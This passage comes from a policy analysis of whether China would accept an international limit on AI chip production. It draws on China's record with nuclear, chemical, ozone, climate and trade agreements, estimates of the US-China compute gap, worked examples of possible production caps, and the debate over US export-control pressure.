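| Missile supplier group | Made pledges to the United States from 1991; applied in 2004 but did not get in | A missile export industry | Some sales | Relief from US sanctions | None |
| Montreal Protocol | Refused the terms of 1987; joined in 1991 | A small but growing industry | Most production after 2010 | Money, technology and a ten-year delay | Yearly reports; checks on funded projects |
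| Kigali Amendment | Resisted until 2013; accepted in 2021 | The world's largest industry | Growth from 2024, then most production by 2045 | A later start than rich countries; more money | Yearly reports |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons and forbids every other member state to acquire any. China called this rule discriminatory, although it was one of the five and benefited from it. *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)* (Zhan, 2022) explains that China sided with the Third World against the nuclear monopoly of the United States and the Soviet Union. In the 1970s, China considered the treaty a conspiracy between the two, according to CGTN's *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*.

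*Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) uses interviews with Chinese officials to trace how China dropped its ideological objection to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and promised to put its nuclear exports under the agency's safeguards. Chinese arms control officials then noticed that their government had already accepted the main duties of the treaty it was refusing to sign, so it would give up nothing by joining.

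China's internal debate over joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began around 1987. The superpowers were starting to reduce their arsenals, which weakened China's objection that the treaty disarmed only the weak, and more developing countries were joining. Some Chinese writers thought the treaty would help keep Japan and Taiwan from building nuclear weapons. China's nuclear industry wanted American reactors, but the United States would not put a 1985 agreement on nuclear trade into effect while China stayed outside the treaty.

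Medeiros thinks China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly, in the short term, because it was isolated after the army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989. France announced in June 1991 that it would join, which would have left China as the only declared nuclear power outside the treaty. Two months later, Japan's Kaifu Toshiki became the first leader of a G7 country to visit China since the killings. Japan had provided about 70 per cent of China's development aid before suspending much of it.

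On 10 August 1991, Premier Li Peng told Japanese Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu that China had decided in principle to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Li also wanted Japan to urge other nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but said this was "not a condition" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1991). The two governments had reportedly settled the matter before the visit (Wilson Center, *Kaifu Toshiki's August 1991 Visit to China*). Sha Zukang, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, later said in an interview that China changed its position "because the trend was very clear" (Wilson Center, 2016).

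China objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on principle for more than twenty years, then dropped the objection within a few years once staying out became embarrassing. This is good evidence that distrust of international rules doesn't make China refuse agreements whatever their terms. But the treaty put no ceiling on China's own weapons, so its decision to join is poor evidence that it would accept a production limit. A chip agreement would also need many members before China felt isolated outside it. About 135 countries had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty by 1991 (Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*), whereas no country has signed a treaty limiting chips.

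### The test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty limited China's nuclear programme while China was behind the United States. By 1996, China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. Ending all testing would preserve the American lead in test data and make it harder for China to develop smaller, lighter warheads.

China limited what it gave up by choosing when to stop testing. On 5 October 1993 it promised to help conclude a test ban treaty by 1996, and it kept that promise, according to CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*. But it carried out a nuclear test the same day and six more over the next three years. The last took place on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before China signed the treaty. By then its weapons designers had presumably learned most of what they urgently needed to know.

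Chinese negotiators also bargained hard over the text. They wanted an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which they set aside only in June 1996. They also wanted on-site inspections to require approval by two-thirds of the treaty's 51-member council (34 votes), while the United States wanted a simple majority (26). The final text requires 30 votes, halfway between the two.

China and the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the same day. It is not in force, because both countries and several others still have to ratify it, so China has accepted monitoring stations on its territory but no visits to its test site. The treaty also doesn't limit the number of warheads. *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, a mid-1990s article by Alastair Iain Johnston that was put online in 2009, estimated that China could double or triple its nuclear forces.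 China has since done roughly that, going from somewhat more than 200 warheads in the 1990s to at least 600 in 2025, by common estimates.

A chip agreement modelled on this one would let Chinese fabs reach some milestone before the limit began. It would probably also leave China free to expand in other ways, such as by making more of the permitted types of chips.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

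The Chemical Weapons Convention involves a whole civilian industry, as a chip agreement would. Many chemicals used in dyes, plastics and pesticides can also go into weapons, so inspectors visit ordinary factories to check what they make.

China signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It and the United States both completed ratification on 25 April 1997, four days before the treaty took effect. China then disclosed former chemical weapons plants, but it had little use for these weapons now that it had nuclear ones. It also had particular reasons to join. The Convention obliges Japan to destroy the hundreds of thousands of chemical shells its army left in China in 1945. It also bars members from trading certain industrial chemicals with non-members, so China's chemical industry would have lost customers if China had stayed out.

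In exchange, China accepted hundreds of inspections under the Convention, mostly at industrial plants. An inspection of an ordinary chemical plant lasts no more than a day unless both sides agree to extend it, and the inspectors give five days' notice. The Convention also allows surprise inspections at any site if another member state suspects cheating, but no member state has ever requested one. China has shown that it will open a large industry to brief, scheduled visits. But the MIRI draft would require continuous monitoring of chip production from fabrication onwards, which no Chinese industry has undergone.

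### The supplier groups

Countries that sell sensitive technology also coordinate their export rules in informal groups, which decide by consensus, so a single member can block an applicant. China joined the Zangger Committee, which interprets the export rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1997, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. It also applied to the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but the United States objected to Chinese companies' missile exports, and China is not a member. China also does not belong to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, or the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers many military and dual-use goods, including chipmaking tools.

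China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China has signed every treaty on non-proliferation and joined "all relevant international organizations". The second claim is true only if the groups that China does not belong to are considered irrelevant. Because such groups exist, a forecast of whether China would join an agreement probably has to consider the other members too. A group of supplier countries, for example, might reject China's application.

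Missiles are the strongest counterexample to the view that China gradually came to accept arms control. Medeiros found that Chinese strategists did not regard missiles as especially dangerous or the Missile Technology Control Regime's rules as a universal norm. The aerospace industry was large, hard to supervise and keen to export. Beijing made a few promises to Washington, usually under threat of sanctions, and then interpreted them narrowly. It also used missile exports to press the United States to limit arms sales to Taiwan.

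### The ozone agreements

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for a production limit, because it capped how much of certain industrial chemicals each country could make and use. The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers then used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans.

Chinese ministries disagreed about joining the Montreal Protocol. Zhao and Ortolano report in *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that the Ministry of Chemical Industry feared for its new CFC plants, and that the State Planning Commission thought the Protocol would hold back growth. The Ministry of Light Industry, which supervised refrigerator makers, wanted to join. The Protocol restricted trade between members and non-members in CFCs and in goods containing them, so Chinese refrigerators would have lost their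 export markets if China had stayed out.

The ministries agreed that China would stay out until the Protocol promised poorer countries money and technology. China then proposed an international fund at a meeting in Helsinki in 1989 and lobbied for it with India. It had bargaining power because it was the largest user of these chemicals in the developing world and could easily have used far more. The member states set up the fund in London in June 1990. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told the meeting that Britain would contribute at least $9 million, or $15 million if other major consumers joined. After the member states adopted the new text, the Chinese delegate said he would recommend ratification (UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990)). China joined a year later.

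China's decision to join the Protocol undermines Branwen's first two premises. China joined once the terms improved, even though officials responsible for growth and the ministry that looked after the affected producers had opposed it. Other exporters, the environmental agency and scientists helped outweigh that opposition. Tang Xiaoyan, a professor at Peking University, had begun studying ozone depletion in 1984, and her research prompted a senior official to send observers to the early negotiations.

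However, the limit did not stop Chinese industry from growing when China most wanted it to, because developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1991 China imported 40 per cent of the CFCs it used. By 1997 it was the world's largest producer of ozone-depleting substances, with 34 per cent of the total, because rich countries had closed their plants while China's were still expanding. China's first binding freeze on CFCs began in 1999, after its industry had caught up, and was set at the average level of 1995 to 1997.

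China waited until 2003 to ratify the later Copenhagen Amendment of 1992, which offered less. The amendment covered methyl bromide, a pesticide for which Chinese farmers had no tested substitute. The environmental agency wanted to ratify it, but the Ministry of Agriculture and the state tobacco monopoly opposed it. A domestic industry can thus delay accession by a decade when the leadership does not care much about the issue.

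The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons, the refrigerants whose quotas later made some Chinese producers rich. China had resisted adding them until Xi and President Obama agreed in June 2013 to work together on reducing them. It accepted the amendment on 17 June 2021 (ChemLinked, *China Officially Accept the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2021), more than a year before the United States ratified it. By then China was the largest producer, so it was limiting an industry it led. But it joined even though American companies held many of the patents on the replacements.

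In one way, the ozone agreements are too favorable a precedent for a chip agreement. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger 2010) attributes their success to the fund and the rules on transferring substitute technologies. Rich countries could pay China to switch from CFCs because substitutes did the same job, but advanced chips have no such substitute. The nearest equivalent to the fund would be access to foreign chips or to computing abroad, and Beijing has shown little enthusiasm for depending on either.

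### Three explanations

Scholars have explained this record in three main ways, and each gives different advice about chips.

In *Learning versus Adaptation* (1996), Johnston asked whether Chinese leaders had learned, coming to believe that unrestrained competition endangered China too, or had only adapted, still seeking as much power as they could get but finding that treaties were now an easier way to pursue it. He concluded that most of China's conduct up to then looked like adaptation, since China had favoured agreements that restricted others more than itself. He later gave more weight to status, arguing in *Social States* (2008) that China accepted real sacrifices in the test ban partly because its diplomats cared how other countries saw them.

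If China only adapts, it will join a chip agreement when the terms hurt the United States at least as much as China, or when they limit something China did not plan to make. If its leaders have learned, they might accept a worse bargain because they fear what the chips could do. Concern for status could also lead China to join, but only after most other countries had. Experience with nuclear testing suggests that concern for status works slowly and that China will first finish what it most needs to do.

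Medeiros thinks American policy did more than anything else to change China's behaviour on nuclear and missile exports. Washington offered trade and better relations, threatened sanctions and raised the subject at nearly every summit. His later book, *Reluctant Restraint*, still gives US diplomacy a "significant and enduring" role. It says that how well this diplomacy worked depended on whether China accepted the underlying norm, whether the government could control Chinese exporters and what else China wanted from its foreign relations.

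His best evidence is that China made promises that went beyond any treaty. In 1997, for example, it agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed. He doubts that China would have made such promises without American pressure. But he says that its decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty had little to do with specific US policies. American pressure therefore explains China's limits on its exports better than its decisions to join treaties.

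On this view, chips in 2026 look more like missiles than nuclear weapons. There is no international norm against making too many AI chips. The industry is large and eager to expand, though its small number of advanced fabs would make it easier to monitor than missile exporters were. The United States has also used much of its leverage. Export controls give China no reason to limit production if it expects them to continue regardless, so Washington would have to offer to relax them. Medeiros also warns that American policies can drive China away from arms control when Beijing thinks they threaten its security. US plans for missile defence had that effect around 2000, and the chip controls may be having it now.

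Kastner, Pearson and Rector explain China's choices by its bargaining position, which depends on how well China would do without an agreement (its "outside options") and whether the agreement can work without China. If China would do badly on its own, it invests in making the agreement succeed. If it would do well on its own and the agreement can work without it, it accepts what others have built and contributes little. If it would do well on its own but the agreement cannot work without it, it holds up the agreement to win concessions.

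The ozone negotiations fit the last of these patterns almost perfectly, although the three scholars' later book does not include them. Judging by the chapter titles a bookseller lists (Kastner (2020)), the scholars think China mostly "accepts" nuclear non-proliferation and has moved from hold-up to investment in climate negotiations. The same government, with the same ideology and history, can thus respond quite differently to different agreements. This is a problem for Branwen's argument, which relies on general traits of China and so predicts much the same response to every agreement.

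Applied to chips, the theory predicts that China's response would depend on the design of the agreement. A supply club can work without China for now, so China has little leverage over it and would probably stay outside. A halt or a worldwide ceiling on production would need China, because Chinese fabs would otherwise take over the market. China could therefore demand a lot in return for joining, such as an end to export controls, a larger share of the ceiling or concessions over Taiwan. It could demand more as its fabs improved, since it would have more to gain by carrying on alone. China would work to make the agreement succeed only if it came to expect open competition to end badly, because it was losing or because its leaders had become afraid of AI.

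This seems the most useful of the three explanations for chips, but outside options are hard to measure in advance, and it is tempting to infer them from what China did. The theory also applies more easily where China can gain without anyone else losing. Britain did not mind China getting better refrigerators in the ozone talks, but American negotiators would object strongly to a chip agreement that led to better Chinese chips.

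### Limiting a strategic industry while behind

None of these cases shows China agreeing to limit the output of an industry it considered vital to its security while a rival was ahead. China's CFC industry was behind when China joined, but it was not strategic and had years to grow before the limit applied. Its hydrofluorocarbon industry was already the world's largest. Chemical weapons were strategic for some countries but no longer for China. The test ban comes closest, because it restricted a vital military technology in which China was far behind. But it did not limit production, and China signed only after completing its tests.

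China has refused when others proposed the kind of limits that a chip agreement would need. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted it to join talks on capping nuclear arsenals. Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Foreign Ministry, replied that China would gladly take part if the United States came down to China's level. China has also stayed out of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which it considers "divorced from the international security reality", according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Every other nuclear-armed country has also stayed out, so this refusal is not specific to China.

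Countries sometimes accept limits on a strategic industry while they are behind. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to keep its battleship fleet at three-fifths the size of the American one. Japan could not have won a building race against American shipyards, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. Nobody has yet offered China a comparable bargain on nuclear weapons or chips, so its record doesn't show whether it would accept one. The record does suggest that China would ask for either enough time to catch up first or an initial limit above its present output.

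## Equal treatment and the cost of agreeing while behind

A government that asks for time to catch up, or for a limit above its present output, may think it deserves the chances that richer countries had, or it may fear that a limit would keep it weaker than its rival. Branwen's fourth premise, that China feels entitled to do whatever Western countries did during their own development, covers only the first reason. People often confuse the two because a country that is behind will ask for much the same terms in either case.

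Concerns about fairness and fear of the other country's lead call for different concessions. Negotiators can meet a claim about fairness with money or a later start, even if the richer country keeps its lead. Neither would reassure a government that fears the lead. That government would sign an agreement that gave it an advantage and refuse one that left it exposed, whether or not the terms were fair.

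### From Kyoto to Paris

China has made the fairness claim most often about the climate. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and rich countries had emitted most of what had built up by the 1990s. The 1992 UN climate convention therefore included the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". The 1997 Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels by 2008–12. China had no target, and its factories could sell credits for emission cuts. China ratified the Protocol in 2002.

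Kyoto's exemption for developing countries made the treaty easy for China to accept but unacceptable in Washington. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. A chip agreement that exempted China would presumably be unacceptable in Washington too.

By the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, China emitted more carbon dioxide each year than any other country. It refused a binding cap but promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP by 40 to 45 per cent between 2005 and 2020, which allowed the total to keep rising. Mark Lynas, who sat in on the leaders' negotiations as an adviser to the Maldives, wrote in *The Guardian* that the Chinese delegate also insisted on deleting a target for rich countries to cut their own emissions by 80 per cent by 2050. If his account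 is right, fairness can't explain the objection, since the target bound only other countries. China more likely objected because the draft also had a goal of halving world emissions by 2050, so once the rich countries' share was fixed, anyone could work out how much was left for China.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 asked every country to set its own target, with no penalty for missing it. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. In September 2025 Xi promised China's first absolute cut in greenhouse gases, to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035. In less than thirty years, China had moved from having no target to having the same kind as everyone else. A chip agreement on these lines would let China set its own ceiling, so it would be easy to join but would probably restrict very little.

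The carbon argument also fits chips less well than Branwen supposed. Old emissions use up a budget that all countries share, but a chip that Intel made in 1995 doesn't limit how many China can make today. China can still claim an equal opportunity, since the United States built its industry with state support and without asking anyone's permission. But if large stocks of AI chips are dangerous, the fact that American firms took the risk first gives other countries little right to add to it, though it might give them a claim to compensation.

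### The WTO waiver and the organisation in Shanghai

The day before Xi announced his climate target, Premier Li Qiang gave up part of a related claim, to "special and differential treatment" at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO grants developing countries this treatment, which includes longer deadlines and smaller tariff cuts, and lets countries declare themselves developing. Li said China would seek no new treatment of this kind in current or future negotiations, a concession Washington had demanded for years.

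China gave up little with the waiver. It keeps the rights it already has and still calls itself a developing country. It had also accepted worse terms than most developing countries when it joined, including a ceiling for some farm subsidies of 8.5 per cent of the value of production, compared with the usual 10 for developing countries. Still, if Beijing considered special treatment a matter of principle, it would hardly have waived it. It seems to treat it as a bargaining position, one it will give up when it gains more from looking like a defender of world trade.

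China has also accepted stricter terms than a poorer rival. Under the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, China had to stop increasing its output in 2024, while India has until 2028. A government that cared only about its relative position would have resisted this, but refrigerants matter much less to national power than chips do.

China still appeals to fairness when it argues about AI. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it had first proposed a year earlier (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). WAICO will be based in Shanghai, and its founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), its aims are to promote cooperation and global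 governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

At a conference in Shanghai the next day, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" and that closer partnerships could prevent "historical injustice in AI" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years and offered 30 countries a Chinese weather-warning system. George Chen, a consultant at the conference, called WAICO China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains and includes Japan, Britain and India.

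In the climate talks, fairness meant permission to emit more, while in AI, Xi uses it to argue that more countries should have more of the technology, some of it Chinese. A production limit would work against this by making chips scarcer and more expensive for countries that have hardly any. Xi has described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, so he would have to explain to its members why he had agreed a limit with Washington without them. The MIRI draft would put him in that position, because its Executive Council would begin with only the United States and China.

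But WAICO could also help him defend a limit. Apart from China, the founders that Xinhua names make few if any advanced chips, so they would have little output to lose. Several of them might welcome a limit that stopped American firms from pulling further ahead, especially if it came with guaranteed access to computing.

Beijing held back from buying Nvidia's H200 on American terms, which include a payment to the US government and testing on American soil. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that, in Beijing's view, accepting these terms could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the rules of the supply chain. China is therefore unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. The pursuit of self-sufficiency also explains the decision, so it is hard to say how much the unfairness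 mattered. A chip agreement could avoid the fairness objection fairly easily by applying the same tests and charges to both countries' chips.

### How far behind China is

Equal tests and charges would leave the American lead unchanged. Estimates of that lead differ, largely because they compare different things. In May 2026 McGuire expected China to produce about 2 per cent as much AI computing power that year as US firms. In a June piece for the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an estimate of 1 to 2 per cent for Huawei alone. Epoch AI compares Huawei only with Nvidia and arrives at just under 4 per cent. An earlier estimate from the Council on Foreign Relations, where McGuire works, was also 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, on deliberately generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei could make. These estimates are closer to the others than they look, because Nvidia is not the only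 American designer of AI chips and 4 per cent of its output is a smaller share of the American total.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined arithmetic performance of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, with that of 23 million H100s. Huawei also depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a type that its Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

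Associated Press' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that industry analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 chips roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures", while Epoch AI puts them at about half the performance of the older H100. Both can be right, because the better version of the Ascend 950 is about half as fast at arithmetic but has comparable memory bandwidth, which often matters more when a finished model is answering users. Training a new model depends more on arithmetic and on mature software. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

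Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market overstates their strength. Beijing has kept out most of the chips Nvidia is permitted to sell in China, so Chinese firms can win the market with inferior products. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026, while the bank UBS expects them to reach that share only in 2028.

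The chips China can already use are a better guide to its position than one year's production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), roughly an eighth of the world total or slightly more. About 900,000 of these come from Chinese-designed chips, 460,000 from legal imports and 450,000 from smuggled chips. Chinese companies rent the remaining million or so in data centres abroad. The smuggled share is especially uncertain, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it at 660,000.

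This helps explain why Chinese AI models lag by months while Chinese chips lag by years. In May 2026 McGuire put the gap in models at eight months. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cited estimates of three to seven months from earlier in the autumn. It predicted that the new American rules on remote access would widen the gap to as much as nine months. At the time, the best American model scored 65 on an index that combines many tests, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Fudan University prefers a figure from March, when the top American model led by only 2.7 per cent on Arena. Arena ranks models by which answers people like better, and people may not notice a difference that harder tests would reveal.

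Some Chinese commentators acknowledge the gap. In Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Xiang Ligang says it "could persist for quite some time", though he expects China to keep pace in making AI cheap and widely available. Kyle Chan, who testified to a US House committee in April 2026, described Chinese policymakers as running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. If they believe they are winning those races, they will worry less about American superiority in compute and about a limit that preserves it.

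Beijing's handling of the H200 supports the same conclusion. Washington approved the sale of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so these chips would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for 2026. A government trying to narrow the gap as fast as possible would have taken as many as it could get. Beijing chose instead to protect its own industry, perhaps because it cared more about its position in 2035 than in 2027.

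### Four limits worked through

If McGuire's estimate is right and American output is set at 100 units of computing power a year, Chinese output is 2. The table compares four possible limits.

| Limit | American output | Chinese output | American output for each Chinese unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 2 | 50 |
| Halving | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Equal ceiling of 20 | 20 | 2 at first, rising to 20 | 10, falling to 1 |
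| Halt that leaves existing stocks | 0 | 0 | None; stocks differ by 10 or 15 to 1 |

Whether the freeze harms China's position depends on what would have happened without it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2028. If all American output did the same, it would reach 400. A Chinese planner who expected China to reach 16 by then would think a freeze hurts China, because it would hold the ratio of American to Chinese output at 50 to 1 when open competition would have brought it down to 25 to 1. A planner who expected the memory shortage to keep Chinese output down to 4 would think the same freeze helps China, because the ratio would otherwise rise to 100 to 1. Official plans are optimistic, as China reportedly wants to raise its output of fairly advanced chips at least fivefold within two years (TrendForce (2026)).

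Halving both countries' output would cut American production from 100 units to 50 and Chinese production from 2 to 1, leaving the ratio at 50 to 1. Whether this helps China depends on how compute is used. AI models tend to improve by similar steps each time developers multiply their compute by the same factor, so if what matters is whose best model is better, the United States would keep about the same advantage. But compute also determines how many copies of a model a country can run at once, for cyber attacks or scientific research, and here the difference matters as well as the ratio. Halving would shrink the American lead from 98 units to 49. It would help China most if some dangerous capability took, say, 60 units a year to build, because the United States could no longer build it and China could not have built it anyway.

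The equal ceiling is the best of the four for China. The United States would have to give up four-fifths of its output immediately, while China could grow tenfold before the ceiling affected it. That would take a little over three years if China's output doubled annually, and by then the two countries would have equal new production. Because these terms favor China, no American government would be likely to offer them unless it was very frightened of AI or expected China to overtake it soon. A ceiling of 50 for the United States and 5 for China might be easier to agree. American output would halve, China's could more than double, and the ratio of American to Chinese output would fall to 10 to 1.

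"Equal" could also mean equal per person, which is how China prefers to compare carbon emissions. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so sharing the present total of 102 units in proportion to population would give China about 82 and the United States 20. Chinese negotiators could defend this split by analogy with emissions, but it would reverse the two countries' positions, so Americans would see it as a bid for supremacy.

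China is much less far behind in chips already in use than in production, so output figures alone don't show all the effects of a halt. Excluding chips it rents, China has about 1.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's figures. The rest of the world, mainly American companies, has about ten times as many. Adding a year of output from Nvidia and Huawei, using Epoch AI's estimates, raises the ratio to about 15 to 1, and each further year at present rates would bring it closer to 50 to 1. The Chinese government should therefore want a halt soon if it expects to stay far behind, but should want to postpone it if it is confident of catching up. These figures are rough and don't account for chips wearing out, other designers' output or smuggled chips.

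Leaving existing stocks alone would still anger people who care about fairness, since it would reward whoever bought the most chips before the deadline. Negotiators could address this by requiring the larger owner to retire some of its chips, or by guaranteeing China time on American ones. China would find guaranteed time less attractive because it fears being cut off.

### When joining would be worth it

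The advantages and costs of joining can be put into a simple condition. China would gain by joining if

D + R > L + I + C

where D is the value to China of the reduced danger from AI, R is the value of holding back the United States, L is the lost Chinese output, I is the cost of inspection, and C is the chance that the Americans cheat multiplied by the harm this would do to China. All of these compare the agreement with what China expects to happen without it. D and R are separate because AI could endanger China in two ways. It could escape everyone's control, whoever built it, or it could work perfectly and make the United States much stronger.

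China could meet the condition without fearing the technology, because a government that gave D no weight could still join if R was large enough. Under the equal ceiling of 20, L is close to zero in the first years, so the benefit of holding back the Americans would only have to outweigh the harm from inspection and cheating. Branwen's argument is weakest here because he treated indifference to the danger as sufficient reason for China to refuse.

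For the freeze, L includes all the growth China gives up, and R is the American growth the freeze prevents. The optimistic planner expected Chinese output to grow by 14 units and American output by 300. He might still accept the freeze if he thought each additional American unit hurt China more than about a twentieth as much as an additional Chinese unit helped it, other drawbacks aside. A planner who measured China's position only by the ratio would refuse. Much therefore depends on how Chinese leaders think about the rivalry, which their public statements seldom describe in such detail.

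Being behind also makes a country more vulnerable to the other side's cheating. If the United States secretly exceeded its limit under the freeze by 5 per cent, it would gain 5 units, two and a half times China's whole output. If China cheated by the same percentage, it would gain a tenth of a unit. China would therefore have reason to want stricter inspection of American factories than the United States would need of Chinese ones. China also has more to lose from what inspectors learn. This problem shrinks as the permitted outputs become more equal.

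Even if the condition were met, China might hold out for better terms instead of joining. The United States has its own condition, with the gains and losses roughly reversed. An agreement needs terms that satisfy both governments, and such terms may exist only if D is large for at least one of them. If both cared only about their relative position, any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

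### The dispute over pressure

McGuire thinks the United States can change China's incentives. He argues that China will not accept real constraints as long as it believes it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. Washington could give in on export controls and hope that China then behaves well, or wait for an AI disaster that frightens Beijing. McGuire instead recommends tightening the controls until the American lead in models grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He expects that Chinese leaders would then be alarmed by American AI and see even modest limits on it as in their interest.

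A wider American lead makes R larger, because an American system two years ahead is more threatening than one eight months ahead. It also makes L smaller, because China gives up less when it has little prospect of winning. McGuire adds that China would be more likely to comply, since it would expect the Americans to use their better AI to detect cheating.

Others in Washington share parts of this view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubted that the May talks would have gone the same way if China had been so far ahead, according to Domino Theory, a news site. In a policy memo summarised in the same article, the American AI company Anthropic argues that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products with less safety testing, and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would profit from the policy it recommends because it competes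 with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, but its argument does not depend on its motives.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that Anthropic had not explained how closer talks on safety could survive "sharper competitive denial". He thought that presenting Chinese progress as the result of theft and loopholes would make technical dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby, a colleague of McGuire's at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants Washington to consider relaxing export controls in return for a pact on AI safety. He calls the controls "an act of aggression" and points out that they have not stopped China from building powerful AI.

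McGuire has a fair answer to Mallaby's last point. Chinese companies trained many of their models on American chips that they bought, rented or smuggled, so the controls leaked, and the record doesn't show that China can do without the chips. The November 2026 rules have already begun to have an effect. Tencent's president told analysts that its model training would slow down, and smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are in a worse position because they have no other large business to support them.

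However, McGuire's plan doesn't explain why the United States would agree to it. He wants China to accept limits in exchange for constraints on American AI. A two-year lead would make Beijing more willing to accept such a deal and Washington less willing, since a country that is winning easily has little reason to limit itself. An administration that had worked for years to widen the lead might still restrain American AI if it feared AI itself. It might also do so if it expected the lead to shrink soon, but then China would probably expect this too and wait.

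Keeping export controls out of the talks, as McGuire wants, would also mean that China could not end the pressure by agreeing, so the controls would lose most of their value as leverage. Washington could instead tighten the controls now and offer to relax them in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was complying. This would combine McGuire's leverage with Mallaby's bargain, but it would also carry the risk McGuire warns of, because China would keep any chips it had received if it later broke the agreement.

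The history of nuclear weapons partly supports his critics. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. It was the only country with the bomb and would have kept its weapons until the inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. It accepted the first agreed ceiling on long-range missiles only in 1972, when it had caught up in numbers. The Washington Naval Treaty, in which Japan accepted a smaller fleet than America's, supports McGuire. The difference may be that Japan had no hope of outbuilding America, while Soviet scientists were already well on the way to a bomb.

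China's government and state media insist that the country is well on its way to a self-sufficient chip industry. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* claims that years of controls have sped this up, and cites a 123 per cent rise in SMIC's profit in the third quarter of 2026. Profit is a poor measure of whether SMIC can make better chips. But the belief matters even if it is mistaken, because McGuire's plan works only if Chinese leaders lose hope of catching up. Each new restriction gives them a reason to lose that hope and also a reason to spend more on chips, which revives it.

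The controls have probably had both effects so far, keeping China's output at a few per cent of America's and making Beijing so wary of American suppliers that it turned down chips its own companies wanted. Pressure therefore seems more likely to produce an agreement if it widens America's lead quickly, before Chinese fabs and memory makers can replace what the controls withhold, and if Washington says early what China would get for agreeing. American policy in late 2026 does better at widening the lead quickly than at telling China what it would get.

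## Whether Chinese leaders think the danger justifies limits

Whether the two governments could agree on any terms depends partly on how much they fear AI itself. Branwen based his fifth premise, that China fears AI little, on a conjecture that East Asians are more comfortable with robots than Westerners are.

### Public attitudes to robots and AI

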